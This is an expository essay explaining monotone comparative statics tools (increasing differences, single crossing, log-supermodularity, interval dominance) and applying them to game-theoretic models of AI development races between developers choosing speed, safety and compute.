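# Single crossing, quasisupermodularity and interval dominance: when an AI race payoff fixes the direction of a developer's choice

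## Race payoffs and the question of direction

A model of an AI race describes two or more developers, usually companies or states, who compete to build a powerful AI system and whose haste raises the chance of a disaster. Researchers use such models to work out whether a change in circumstances, such as a larger prize, a faster rival or more expensive computing power ("compute"), would make a developer speed up or take more care. This question belongs to comparative statics, the study in economics of how the best choice changes in response to something outside the chooser's control. Monotone comparative statics deals only with the direction of that change, up or down.

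*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy compute and divide it between performance, which wins the race, and safety, which prevents disaster. In this model, a higher compute price can make the race either safer or more dangerous. With identical developers, it makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if θ > α/β, where α and β measure how steeply safety and performance grow with the compute behind them, and θ measures how fast safety erodes as performance rises. If both safety and performance grow with the square root of compute, a higher price lowers the risk of disaster when θ > 1 and raises it when θ < 1.

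### The parts of a race payoff

A payoff is the number u(x, t) that a developer maximises. The choice x is whatever the developer controls, such as its speed or its level of precaution. The parameter t is anything the developer takes as given: the prize, the compute price, a rival's speed. The best choice at t is the x that makes u(x, t) largest. In race models the payoff is usually an expected value, and many published ones are close relatives of this template:

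u = (1 − D)·[p·V + (1 − p)·L] − D·d − c

V is the prize and p is the chance of winning it. D is the chance of disaster, and d is what the developer loses if it happens. L is what a rival's win is worth to the developer. The last term, c, is the cost of effort, such as the bill for compute. The choice x affects the payoff through p, D and c, and more speed typically raises all three.

Jensen and colleagues use every part of the payoff. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early model on which much later work builds, has no cost of effort, and the danger depends only on the winning team's precautions. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), a recent model of competing AI laboratories, gives every laboratory a stake B that it keeps if a rival wins but loses in a disaster.

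| Part | Jensen and colleagues | Armstrong and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from winning | 1 | 1 | Π + B |
| Chance of winning | own share of total performance | highest "capability minus safety" wins | depends smoothly on arrival dates |
| Chance of disaster | combines every developer's safety (base case) | 1 − s, with s the winner's safety | grows with the average hazard of all laboratories |
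| Payoff from a rival's win | 0 | 1 − e, with e the enmity between teams | B |
| Payoff from a disaster | −d | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of effort | price of compute times amount | none | none, though late arrival shrinks the payoff |

The gap V − L, rather than V alone, makes winning worth some risk. If a rival's success were as good as its own, a developer would gain nothing by arriving first. Modellers disagree a good deal about this gap. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, puts the runner-up's payoff near zero, reasoning that the first general AI would dominate every military and economic field. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, leave the gap open and let the winner's advantage range from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all).

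Some races fit the template only loosely. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models one in which two firms earn streams of profit instead of competing for a single prize. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's. Development has no direct cost, but a disaster permanently ends both streams.

### The calculus method and where it breaks

Take a developer who picks a speed x between 0 and 1. It beats its rival with probability x and, independently, its haste causes a disaster with probability x. It collects a prize t only if it wins and nothing goes wrong, and every other outcome pays zero. Speed costs k per unit. Then

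u(x, t) = t·x(1 − x) − k·x

At a smooth peak the slope of the payoff is zero. This is the first-order condition, here t(1 − 2x) − k = 0, and it gives a best speed of x\* = ½ − k/(2t). To see how x\* moves with the prize, differentiate the first-order condition itself with respect to t, keeping in mind that x\* depends on t. For any payoff that is smooth enough the result is

dx\*/dt = −u_xt / u_xx

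where the subscripts stand for partial derivatives. At a proper peak u_xx is negative, so the answer has the sign of u_xt, which records whether a higher t raises the gain from a little more x. In the example u_xt = 1 − 2x and u_xx = −2t. With k = 1 and t = 2 the best speed is ¼, and it rises at a rate of ⅛ per unit of prize.

Sarver (2023), in *Microeconomic Theory Lecture Notes*, lists this method's assumptions. A best choice must exist, and it must lie in the interior of the allowed range. The payoff must be twice continuously differentiable and strictly concave in x, so its slope falls throughout and it has only one peak. Even the toy example can violate the interior assumption. With k = 1 and a prize of ½, the formula gives a speed of −½, but the true best speed is 0 and remains 0 until the prize exceeds 1.

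Race models often break these assumptions. Roussel and colleagues let each state choose between only two safety levels, 1 for a pause and 0.85 for racing, "to reflect how governments actually decide". Tan's players choose whether to deploy or wait. Because both models offer only two options, the best choice can't be found by setting the slope of the payoff to zero.

Winner-take-all prizes make payoffs jump. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose between Safe development, which adds one step of progress, and Unsafe, which adds one and a half. Whoever has more progress at the end takes a prize of 100, and a tie gives each player 50, so even the smallest possible lead is worth 50 more than a tie. A team in the Armstrong model that knows its rival's score faces the same kind of jump. Fudenberg and Koh also allow a jump in the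 hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time given that none has happened yet, as soon as capability passes the safety threshold.

Best choices also cluster at the edge of the range. In Gan's model, laboratories reserve 5 per cent of their compute for safety, so research can take at most 95 per cent. In the calibrated race with four or five laboratories, research takes exactly that maximum.

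Gan also reports a case with several peaks. The model covers a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If an unrestrained takeoff lasts nine months, one can still choose the strength of the contest so that the first-order condition holds with half of all compute in research. But that point is a local minimum of the laboratory's payoff. If its rivals stay at 50 per cent, a laboratory does better by slowing almost to zero or by racing to the upper limit. Because u_xx is positive at the minimum, the calculus formula gives the wrong sign. Sarver explains that the reversal is only apparent, since a developer would never choose a point that minimises its payoff. Gan therefore checked the reported equilibria with a numerical search over the whole range of research shares.

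### Increasing differences

There is a way to find the direction without slopes. It goes back to Topkis (1978), in *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice*, who gave general conditions under which the solutions of an optimisation problem rise with a parameter. For a single choice the condition is increasing differences. A payoff has it if, for every pair of choices x′ > x and every pair of parameter values t′ > t,

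u(x′, t′) − u(x, t′) ≥ u(x′, t) − u(x, t)

In words, the gain from moving up from x to x′ never shrinks as the parameter rises. For a smooth payoff on an interval, this is equivalent to u_xt ≥ 0 everywhere.

To prove that best choices then rise, suppose instead that a choice a is best at t and a lower choice b is best at a higher value t′. The gain from switching from b to a is at least zero at t, because a is best there, and by increasing differences it is at least as large at t′. But it cannot be positive at t′, because b is best there. The gain is therefore zero in both cases, so the best choice can fall from a to b only if the two are tied at both t and t′.

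This argument does not assume that the payoff is differentiable or has a single peak. Barthel and Sabarwal (2017), in *Directional Monotone Comparative Statics*, count this as an advantage of the approach because it allows for a finite set of choices, jumps in the payoff, and several optima.

Ties aside, a higher compute price never makes a developer buy more compute if its payoff is R(x) − k·x, where x is the amount of compute it buys, k is the price per unit, and R(x) is the rest of the payoff. This holds however many jumps and peaks R has, because each one-unit rise in the price reduces the gain from buying a larger amount x′ instead of x by x′ − x. The payoff in Jensen and colleagues' model has this form once the rivals' choices are held fixed, because the price multiplies total compute and appears nowhere else. The argument doesn't determine how the developer divides its compute between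 safety and performance, and the condition θ > α/β arises from that division.

Increasing differences can fail even when the best choice rises, because it compares gains in fixed units of payoff. In the toy example with k = 1, raising the speed from ½ to 1 changes the payoff by −1 at a prize of 2 and by −1.5 at a prize of 4. The change falls as the prize grows, so increasing differences fails, even though the best speed rises from ¼ to ⅜. Dividing the payoff by the prize t, which measures it in prizes instead of dollars, leaves the developer's ranking of speeds at any given prize the same. But the two changes become −0.5 and −0.375, so the change now rises with the prize, as it does for every other increase in speed. The rescaled payoff therefore satisfies increasing differences and the original does not, although the developer behaves identically under both.

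A condition of this sort is cardinal: it depends on the size of payoff differences. A payoff that satisfies it fixes the direction of the developer's choice, but a payoff may fail it only because of the units the modeller chose. Ordinal conditions avoid this problem because they depend only on how the choices are ranked. They include the single-crossing property and quasisupermodularity, from Milgrom and Shannon's *Monotone Comparative Statics* (1994), and John Quah and Bruno Strulovici's interval dominance order.

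### Ties and the strong set order

With several best choices at once, "the best choice rises" needs a definition. The usual one is the strong set order. A set of best choices B is at least as high as a set A if, whenever some a in A is larger than some b in B, both a and b belong to both sets. For example:

- {slow, medium} followed by {medium, fast} counts as a rise.
- {slow, fast} followed by {medium} does not, because a developer who had picked fast would have to come down.

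The strong set order still lets an individual developer move down between choices that are tied both before and after, which is the loophole in the proof above. If each set has a largest and a smallest member, neither falls. If each set has a single member, the order reduces to the ordinary "greater than or equal to".

An empty set of best choices satisfies the definition automatically, so the existence of a best choice has to be checked separately. In a race, one may not exist. If a developer can choose any speed, needs only to be ahead of a known rival, and adds danger with every increase in speed, it wants the smallest possible lead. When a tie splits the prize, there is no best choice, because any lead could be made smaller.

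### From a claim to a test

These conditions establish which way the choice moves, but not how far. The calculus method gave a rate of ⅛ in the toy example, whereas increasing differences implies only that the choice does not fall. It could rise a lot or not move at all. In Gan's baseline calibration, the research share rises from 11 per cent with two laboratories to 50 with three and 95 with four, then stays at 95 with five. All of these steps are consistent with a share that never falls, and telling them apart requires the full calibration.

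A modeller checking a claim about a race has to start with what is being chosen and how the choices are ordered. Armstrong and colleagues let teams choose safety, whereas Gan's laboratories choose research, so "a higher choice" means more care in the first model and more haste in the second. The range of allowed choices also matters. When Gan raises the safety share from 5 to 25 per cent, the ceiling on research drops from 95 to 75, so the parameter changes the available options as well as the payoff.

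The next step is to choose the parameter and decide what to hold constant. "A larger prize" could mean a larger Π in Gan's payoff, which widens the gap between winning and losing, or a larger B, which raises the payoffs from winning and losing by the same amount. The parameter need not vary continuously. Amir and Rietzke (2025), in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"*, point out that economists often compare just two regimes, such as a tax and a subsidy, or two decision makers, such as a firm and a social planner.

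The test depends on the kind of choice. Single crossing is the natural tool for one ordered choice. If the developer sets speed and safety together, the modeller also needs quasisupermodularity because, as Amir and Rietzke describe, a parameter affects each choice directly and also indirectly, through the way the choices reinforce each other. Interval dominance suits decisions about when to stop, such as how long to test a system before release.

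Last, the modeller has to translate the result into a statement about the race. The tests hold rivals' choices fixed, but rivals may react. Knowing whether a developer speeds up also doesn't determine whether the danger rises or falls. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that split scarce resources between speed and safety. More resources per firm always bring forward the expected arrival of general AI, but their effect on the risk of doom, given that such an AI arrives, changes sign at a critical market size. Above that same size, firms race even though reaching the goal has negative expected value for them.

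## Testing one choice: the single-crossing property

Increasing differences restricts the size of the gain from a higher choice, but a developer deciding whether to speed up needs to know only the gain's sign. The single-crossing property of Milgrom and Shannon restricts the sign and leaves the size free. A payoff has the property if two statements hold for every pair of choices x′ > x and every pair of parameter values t′ > t:

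- Weak half: if u(x′, t) ≥ u(x, t), then u(x′, t′) ≥ u(x, t′).
- Strict half: if u(x′, t) > u(x, t), then u(x′, t′) > u(x, t′).

So if a higher choice is better than a lower one at a low parameter, it is still better at a high one. The property is called single crossing because, for any two fixed choices, the gain from the higher one, u(x′, t) − u(x, t), plotted against t, can cross zero only once, going up, although it may stay at zero for a stretch. Sarver points out that this is different from saying that two curves of the payoff against x, drawn at different values of t, cross once.

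The property needs both halves because of ties. Suppose a developer can go slow or fast. If fast is strictly better at a small prize and the two tie at a large one, the weak half holds and the strict half fails. The set of best choices goes from {fast} to {slow, fast}, so the developer may slow down as the prize grows. If the two tie at the small prize and slow is strictly better at the large one, the strict half holds and the weak half fails. The set then goes from {slow, fast} to {slow}, so a developer who had picked fast must switch to slow. Neither change is an increase in the strong set order.

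### Why the best choice rises

Milgrom and Shannon prove that, for a single choice, single crossing makes the set of best choices rise with the parameter in the strong set order. Sarver gives a short proof, which starts by supposing that a is best at t and a lower choice b is best at a higher value t′.

1. Since a is best at t, it is at least as good as b there. By the weak half it is at least as good as b at t′ too, so a is also best at t′.
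2. If b were not best at t, a would be strictly better than b at t. By the strict half, a would then be strictly better at t′ as well, which is impossible because b is best there. So b is also best at t.

As with increasing differences, the choice can therefore fall from a to b only if a and b tie at both parameter values. If the gain from every higher choice instead crosses zero from above, then by the same argument the best choice falls.

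To compare two regimes or two decision makers, Amir and Rietzke define single crossing directly between two payoff functions. The function f dominates g by single crossing if every increase in x that raises g also raises f, and every increase in x that leaves g no lower also leaves f no lower. For smooth payoffs, this holds if the slope of f is at least as large as that of g everywhere. Suppose a public planner shares a developer's payoff but counts a larger loss from a disaster. The planner's payoff is then the developer's minus an extra loss times D(x), the chance of disaster at speed x. If D rises with speed, any increase in speed that is worthwhile for the planner is also worthwhile for the developer. Ties aside, the developer therefore goes at least as fast as the planner would like, whatever the shape of the rest of the payoff.

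### Three speeds

A developer chooses among three speeds, and a faster rival lowers its payoff at all of them.

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower rival (low t) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Faster rival (high t) | 1 | 2 | 2.2 |

The gain from moving from slow to medium drops from 2 in the upper row to 1 in the lower, so increasing differences fails. Single crossing still holds. Moving from slow to medium raises the payoff in both rows, and so does moving from slow to fast, with gains of 1 and 1.2. Moving from medium to fast lowers the payoff by 1 in the upper row, so single crossing doesn't restrict that pair, and raises it by 0.2 in the lower row. The best choice moves from medium to fast, even though the developer is worse off against the faster rival.

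### How to check the property

One can check every pair by hand when there are only three speeds and two parameter values, but for a continuous choice it is easier to try sufficient conditions, starting with the simplest.

**Increasing differences.** A payoff has increasing differences if the gain from a higher choice never shrinks as the parameter rises. A positive gain then stays positive, so increasing differences implies single crossing. This is the condition to try first because, for a smooth payoff, it can be checked from the sign of one cross-derivative. In the race template, the loss from a disaster, d, appears only in the term −D(x)·d. If speed raises the chance of disaster, a larger d reduces the gain from every increase in speed. A larger d therefore never makes a developer go faster, however the chance of winning and the cost of effort depend on speed.

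If the payoff is always positive, a higher choice x′ beats x exactly when the ratio u(x′, t)/u(x, t) exceeds 1. If that ratio never falls as t rises, it cannot drop back below 1, so single crossing holds. Economists call such a payoff log-supermodular because the condition is the same as increasing differences in the logarithm of u. In the three-speed example, the payoff ratio of medium to slow rises from 1.5 to 2 and that of fast to medium rises from about 0.83 to 1.1, so the payoff passes this test even though it does not have increasing differences.

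The test suits races in which the payoff is a product. Suppose effort is free, and a disaster and a rival's win are both worth zero. The payoff is then p·(1 − D)·V, and its logarithm is the sum of log p, log(1 − D) and log V. If the rival's speed r affects only the chance of winning, the other two terms don't matter. Let p = x/(x + r), the developer's share of total speed. Moving from x up to x′ multiplies p by

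(x′/x) · (x + r)/(x′ + r)

which rises with r. A faster rival therefore never makes this developer slow down, however steeply the danger climbs with its own speed.

Suppose V = 1 and D equals the developer's speed x, which runs from 0 to 1. When the rival's speed rises from ⅛ to ⅘, the payoff gain from moving from x = 0.1 to x = 0.2 shrinks from about 0.092 to 0.06, so increasing differences fails. But the ratio of the payoff at x = 0.2 to the payoff at x = 0.1 rises from about 1.23 to 1.6, and the developer's best speed rises from ¼ to ⅖.

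If the payoff includes a cost of effort or a loss in a disaster, it is no longer a product, and its logarithm no longer splits into separate terms. The argument also fails if the rival's speed changes the proportion by which the developer's own haste cuts the chance of survival. Negative payoffs have no logarithm, though sometimes one can discard the choices that produce them. Sarver does so for a monopolist whose demand is p^(−α) at price p and whose unit cost is c. Profit has neither increasing nor decreasing differences in p and α, and it is negative below cost. But any best price is above cost, where the logarithm of profit has decreasing differences, so the firm charges less as demand becomes more elastic.

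**The Spence–Mirrlees test.** Some developers face a frontier along which they must give up some safety to get a better chance of winning. Let p be the chance of winning if no disaster happens, s the chance of avoiding a disaster, and U(p, s, t) the developer's payoff. The marginal rate of substitution, U_p/U_s, is the rate at which the developer would give up safety for a better chance of winning. If, at every mix of p and s, this rate never falls as t rises, then a higher t moves the developer's choice along the frontier, if at all, towards a higher p and a lower s.

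Indifference curves, which join mixes that the developer values equally, show why. Suppose A is a safer point on the frontier, B is a riskier one, and B is at least as good as A at the low parameter. With p on the horizontal axis and s on the vertical, B then lies on or above the indifference curve through A. At the high parameter the developer is willing to give up more safety, so the curve through A falls more steeply and is lower than before at B's value of p. B is therefore still at least as good as A, and strictly better if it was strictly better before. The curves through A must extend as far as B, but the frontier can have any shape, including one with kinks or one made up of a few separate points.

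The race template without a cost of effort gives U = s·[pV + (1 − p)L] − (1 − s)·d, where L is what a rival's win is worth to the developer. The rate is

U_p/U_s = s(V − L) / [L + d + p(V − L)]

A larger prize V raises this rate as long as L + d is positive. With L = 0, d = 1 and both probabilities at one half, a developer facing a prize of 1 would give up a third of a percentage point of safety for one more percentage point of winning chance, and two thirds of a point if the prize were 4. A larger loss d or a larger L lowers the rate. If L and d are both zero, V cancels out and the prize has no effect on the choice.

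The test requires the frontier to stay fixed. A faster rival usually moves it by lowering the chance of winning at every level of safety, so the test can't determine how the developer responds. It works best for changes in the developer's payoffs, such as the prize for winning or the loss from a disaster.

The test is named after the economists Michael Spence and James Mirrlees. *Single-Crossing Differences on Distributions* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2019) describes Spence's setting, in which workers use education to signal their ability and earn a higher wage. If preferences over wages and education satisfy single crossing in ability, more able workers get more education in every equilibrium.

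A payoff that fails all of these tests may still have the property, and then the last resort is to work out the gain and look at its sign. In the toy race from the previous section, with payoff t·x(1 − x) − k·x and a positive cost k, the gain from moving up from x to x′ is

(x′ − x)·[t(1 − x − x′) − k]

If x and x′ add up to 1 or more, the bracket is negative at every prize. If they add up to less than 1, the bracket rises with t and crosses zero once. The single-crossing property holds in both cases, so the best speed rises with the prize even though the payoff does not have increasing differences.

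### When the condition is necessary

A payoff can violate single crossing and still have a best choice that rises. Change one number in the three-speed example, so that medium pays 0.9 instead of 2 against the faster rival:

| | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower rival (low t) | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Faster rival (high t) | 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

The developer still moves from medium to fast. But going from slow to medium now raises the developer's payoff in the upper row and not in the lower one, which violates the property. The violation doesn't change the direction of the developer's choice while the fastest speed is available. If that speed is removed, for example by a regulator's ban, the best choice falls from medium to slow when the rival speeds up.

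If a pair of choices violates either half of the property, the set of best choices fails to rise when the developer can choose only between those two. Sarver concludes that single crossing is the weakest condition that makes the best choice rise for every possible set of options. Quah and Strulovici, in *Comparative Statics, Informativeness, and the Interval Dominance Order*, stress that a weaker condition is enough for someone who cares about just one set of options, or only about unbroken ranges of them. Their interval dominance order is the weaker condition for unbroken ranges.

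Whether a modeller needs the full single-crossing property depends on the claim. The claim that a faster rival makes the developer speed up in this model concerns one set of available speeds, so it can hold even if single crossing fails. Claiming that this happens whatever limits a government places on training covers many sets of speeds, and requires the full property if those limits can rule out any combination of speeds.

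A payoff with single crossing can lose it when x has a price. Sarver proves that u(x, t) − k·x has single crossing at every price k, positive or negative, if and only if u has increasing differences. If u never falls as x rises, single crossing at every positive price is enough to guarantee increasing differences. In the original three-speed example, suppose the speeds use one, two and three units of compute, and the payoffs in the first table leave out its cost. At a price of 1.5 per unit, the payoffs become 2.5, 3 and 0.5 against the slower rival, and −0.5, −1 and −2.3 against the faster one. The best choice now falls from medium to slow as the rival gets faster. At any price between 1 and 2, medium is better than slow against the slower rival but worse against the faster one, because the gain from slow to medium, before the cost of compute, drops from 2 to 1.

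### Whether the choice moves at all

Like increasing differences, single crossing allows the choice to stay the same as the parameter rises, or to fall from one tied best choice to another. Shannon (1995), in *Weak and Strong Monotone Comparative Statics*, gives a weaker variant of the property, under which one can pick a best choice at each parameter value so that the picks never fall, and a stronger variant, under which the picks never fall however one chooses among ties.

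Strict single crossing gives the stronger conclusion that a developer never chooses a lower speed when t rises, even if several speeds tie for best. It requires that if a higher speed x′ is at least as good as a lower speed x at t, then x′ is strictly better at every higher t′. Suppose a developer picks a at t and a lower speed b at t′. Since a was at least as good as b at t, it must be strictly better at t′, so b cannot be best there.

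Strict single crossing does not guarantee that the choice strictly rises. The toy race satisfies it, yet with k = 1 the best speed stays at zero for every prize up to 1. Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, give conditions for a strict rise, using first-order conditions and a stronger version of single crossing stated in derivatives. In the simplest case, the payoff is smooth, the best speed lies strictly inside the allowed range, and the slope of the payoff with respect to speed strictly rises with t at every speed. When t rises, the slope at the old best speed goes from zero to positive, so a slightly higher speed does better. Since the best speed cannot fall, it must rise. Baldenius and Reichelstein (2000) apply the result to a monopolist whose customers all become willing to pay more, and show that for a class of demand curves the firm charges a strictly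 higher price.

This argument doesn't need the payoff to have a single peak, but like the calculus method, it needs a smooth payoff and an interior best choice. It therefore fails for a laboratory stuck at its research cap or a state that can only pause or race. A kink in the payoff can also keep the best choice from changing. Suppose a developer earns t per unit of speed and pays a fine of 10 for each unit above a limit of ½. The gain from any increase in speed strictly rises with t, but for any t between 0 and 10 the developer stays exactly at the limit.

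### Strategies with no obvious order

The choices so far have had a natural order, from slow to fast or from careless to careful, but development strategies often don't. A company might publish its model weights, join a shared international project or build in secret, and it isn't clear which of these is "higher".

*Single-Crossing Differences in Convex Environments* (Kartik, Lee and Rappoport, 2022), a later version of their 2019 paper, starts without any order on the choices. It requires only that, for each pair of choices, the difference in payoff changes sign in at most one direction as the parameter rises. Apart from some details about ties, this is equivalent to what they call interval choice, which means that if a developer picks a strategy from a menu at both a low and a high parameter value, it also picks that strategy from the same menu at every value in between. The condition also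 holds exactly when the strategies can be ordered so that choice rises with the parameter on every menu.

The signs of the differences then supply the order. Take these invented payoffs at three sizes of prize:

| | Small prize | Medium prize | Large prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Join | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Build in secret | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Joining is worse than publishing at the small prize and better at the other two, so joining ranks above publishing. Building in secret is worse than both until the prize is large, so it ranks highest. As the prize grows, the company publishes, then joins, then builds in secret. The modeller can't reverse any of these rankings, because Kartik and colleagues show that every order that works must agree with the one the signs give. The modeller can choose how to order a pair only when one strategy is better at every parameter value.

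If joining is the safest of the three strategies, a growing prize first makes the company more careful and then less so. The company's choice is monotone in the order that the payoffs give, but not in an order by care, so the modeller cannot conclude that a larger prize means less care.

Sometimes no ordering of the strategies works. If joining had a payoff of 1.5 at the large prize instead of 5, it would be worse than publishing, then better, then worse again as the prize grew. With all three strategies available, the company would still publish, then join, then build in secret. But if a treaty ruled out secret projects, the company would publish, then join, then publish again, which is not a steady rise under either ranking of the two.

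A development strategy is a gamble over outcomes, and single crossing can hold between sure outcomes but fail between gambles. Kartik and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, which fit a race well if they are read as a disaster, a rival's win and the developer's own win. The payoffs are 0, t² + ½ and 2, with t running from −1 to 1. The ranking of the outcomes never changes, so every pair satisfies the condition. But the payoff from a certain win for the rival, minus the expected payoff from an even gamble between disaster and the developer's own win, is t² − ½. This is positive at t = −1, negative at 0 and positive again at 1, which violates single crossing. A modeller therefore has to test the expected payoffs of the strategies themselves.

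Their main theorem shows how demanding the condition is when every gamble is available. If the parameter has a lowest and a highest value, then after a suitable rescaling the payoff at each value must be a weighted average of the payoffs at the two ends, with the weight shifting steadily towards the upper end. In a race with three outcomes and no cost of effort, this comes down to one number. Put a disaster at 0 and the developer's own win at 1. A rival's win, which the developer likes less than its own win but more than a disaster, then sits at

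ℓ = (L + d)/(V + d)

If the parameter changes only the payoffs V, L and d, not each strategy's odds, some order of the strategies works for every menu exactly when ℓ moves in one direction. The order ranks strategies by the chance that a rival wins. When ℓ falls, for instance because the prize has grown, the strategies most likely to end in a rival's win lose the most value, so the developer moves to ones where a rival is less likely to win.

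With the rivals' behaviour fixed and ties aside, a larger prize never leads this developer to a safer strategy. Suppose the developer switches from strategy b to strategy a when ℓ falls, and a gives the rival a smaller chance of winning. If a also had a smaller chance of disaster, the developer's own chance of winning would rise by the sum of the two reductions, and a would have been the better choice even before ℓ fell. So a must carry at least as high a chance of disaster as b. The modeller can show this without deciding whether secrecy is "faster" than publication.

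## Which changes to a payoff leave the direction intact

Modellers usually revise a payoff, for example by converting dollars into shares of the prize, multiplying by a chance of survival, subtracting a compute bill, or averaging over rivals' plans that the developer cannot see. Some of these changes cannot affect the direction of the developer's choice, but others can reverse it, even if the original payoff had the single-crossing property.

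### Rescaling the whole payoff

Suppose a modeller replaces u(x, t) with g(u(x, t), t), where g strictly increases with the payoff at each value of t but may be a different function at each value. Then, for any two choices x and x′,

u(x′, t) ≥ u(x, t) exactly when g(u(x′, t), t) ≥ g(u(x, t), t)

and the same holds with > in place of ≥. All three ordinal conditions consist of comparisons of this kind:

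- Single crossing links the ranking of x and x′ at t to their ranking at t′.
- Interval dominance does the same, but only for pairs in which x′ is best, at t, on the whole range from x to x′. Whether x′ is best there depends only on comparisons at t.
- Quasisupermodularity, for a developer with several choices, links two rankings at the same t. If raising one choice pays when the others are low, it must still pay when they are high.

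Each of these comparisons is between payoffs at the same parameter value, so g can differ between t and t′. The change leaves the result of every comparison the same, so a payoff satisfies each condition after the change exactly when it did before. The change need not preserve increasing differences, because that condition compares gains across parameter values.

Suppose a developer's payoffs from going slow, medium and fast are 4, 6 and 5. A rival then starts taking risks that cause a disaster with probability ½ whatever this developer does, and a disaster is worth zero to the developer. The payoffs halve to 2, 3 and 2.5. The gain from moving from slow to medium shrinks from 2 to 1, so increasing differences fails. But medium is still best and fast is still second, so the developer has no reason to change its speed. If a disaster is worth −2 instead of zero, the payoffs become 1, 2 and 1.5,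 which rank the speeds in the same way.

The hazard has to scale the whole payoff for this to work. Suppose the developer pays for its compute whether or not the rival causes a disaster. With S for the chance that the rival doesn't, R(x) for the rest of the payoff and k for the price of compute, the payoff is S·R(x) − k·x, and S scales only the first term. Dividing everything by S is safe, because S does not depend on x, and it gives

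R(x) − (k/S)·x

A more dangerous rival therefore affects this developer exactly as a higher compute price would, so, ties aside, it never makes the developer buy more compute. Sarver applies the same technique, which comes from Shannon and Milgrom, to a monopolist whose market grows. Dividing profit by the number of customers shows that, for any demand curve, each customer buys more as the market grows if marginal cost falls with output, and less if marginal cost rises.

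A transformation that is not strictly increasing, such as rounding, can change which speeds look best. If the rival's hazard were severe enough to cut the payoffs to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.25, rounding to whole numbers would tie all three speeds at zero, and slow would wrongly join the set of best choices. Dividing by something the developer controls can also change the result. If the three speeds use one, two and three units of compute, the original payoffs per unit of compute are 4, 3 and about 1.7. Slow now looks best, although the developer still earns most at medium speed.

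### Subtracting a cost

The previous section gave Sarver's result that a payoff keeps single crossing at every price of x only if it has increasing differences. The proof is short, and a version works for any cost c(x) that depends on the choice but not on the parameter.

If the payoff has increasing differences, the cost leaves the direction intact. It reduces the gain from x to x′ by c(x′) − c(x) at both parameter values, so if the gain did not shrink as the parameter rose before, it still doesn't. If increasing differences fails, then for some pair x′ > x the gain shrinks from G at t to G′ at a higher value t′. A cost that is higher for x′ than for x by an amount strictly between G′ and G makes x′ better than x at t and worse at t′. If the cost also makes every other choice prohibitively expensive, the developer's best choice falls from x′ to x as the parameter rises from t to t′.

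A small charge is enough to change the result for the halved payoffs. Suppose a regulator charges 1.5 for an audit of any developer that goes faster than slow, and the developer pays before it knows whether the rival will cause a disaster. The payoffs are now 4, 4.5 and 3.5 without the rival's hazard, and 2, 1.5 and 1 with it. The hazard, which had no effect on the developer's speed before the audit was introduced, now makes the developer drop from medium to slow.

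A modeller who knows something about the cost can use a weaker condition than increasing differences. *Monotone comparative statics with separable objective functions* gives conditions for a payoff with two parts. The first part must not fall as the parameter rises, and some increasing concave transformation of it, such as the logarithm, must have increasing differences. The second part must have increasing differences and must not rise with the choice. A cost that grows with speed meets this last requirement when it enters the payoff as a negative term.

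In the logarithm case, suppose the higher speed is worth its extra cost at t. Then it must bring in at least as much as the lower speed before costs, so the ratio of the higher speed's amount to the lower speed's is at least 1. At t′ neither this ratio nor the lower speed's amount is smaller, so the difference between the two amounts is no smaller and the higher speed is still worth its extra cost. The toy race t·x(1 − x) − k·x passes this test because a larger prize t raises the first term without changing its ratios between speeds.

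A faster rival usually violates this condition because it lowers the developer's payoff. Suppose the developer wins a prize of 16 with probability x/(x + r), where x is the developer's speed and r is the rival's, and each unit of the developer's speed costs 1. Before subtracting the cost, the logarithm of the payoff has increasing differences, as the previous section showed, but a faster rival lowers the payoff at every speed. The developer's best speed is 4√r − r, as long as this is positive. It rises from 3 to 4 as r increases from 1 to 4, then falls back to 3 when r reaches 9.

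Costs can also break quasisupermodularity. Suppose a developer can raise its speed, its safety spending, or both. Its payoff is 0 if it raises neither, 3 if it raises only one and 4 if it raises both. Raising speed increases the payoff by 3 when safety spending is low and by 1 when it is high, and raising safety spending does the same at low and high speed. If raising speed also carries a cost of 2, it increases the payoff by 1 when safety spending is low but reduces it by 1 when safety spending is high, so quasisupermodularity fails.

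Amir and Rietzke showed how to avoid this problem when comparing two policies. In one of their examples, a monopolist chooses its output and research spending under either a tax on emissions, which rise with output, or a subsidy for research. The payoffs under the two policies need not be quasisupermodular. If the payoff with no policy is quasisupermodular, the tax only discourages output, and the subsidy only encourages research, then both choices are at least as high under the subsidy as under the tax, ties aside. The result follows from comparing each policy with the case of no policy.

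### Multiplying by a factor that depends on the choice

Many race payoffs include the factor 1 − D(x), the chance that the developer's own haste doesn't cause a disaster. Researchers know very little about how this chance falls with speed, so a modeller would like the direction of the developer's choice not to depend on how it falls.

Let the payoff u be positive and multiply it by any positive factor m(x). The higher choice x′ now beats x when

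u(x′, t)/u(x, t) > m(x)/m(x′)

When a positive payoff f(x, t) is multiplied by a positive factor m(x), a higher choice x′ beats a lower choice x if f(x′, t)/f(x, t) > m(x)/m(x′). The right-hand side does not depend on t, so if the left-hand ratio never falls as t rises, a higher choice that beats a lower one at t still does so at any higher t′, whatever the factor. If the ratio falls for some pair, a factor with m(x)/m(x′) strictly between the ratio's two values reverses the ranking of that pair as t rises. If that factor is also close to zero at every other choice, the developer's best choice falls. The direction therefore survives every factor only if the payoff is log-supermodular. If the factor represents danger that can only increase with speed, the ratio needs to be checked only for pairs in which the faster speed has the higher payoff before the factor is applied.

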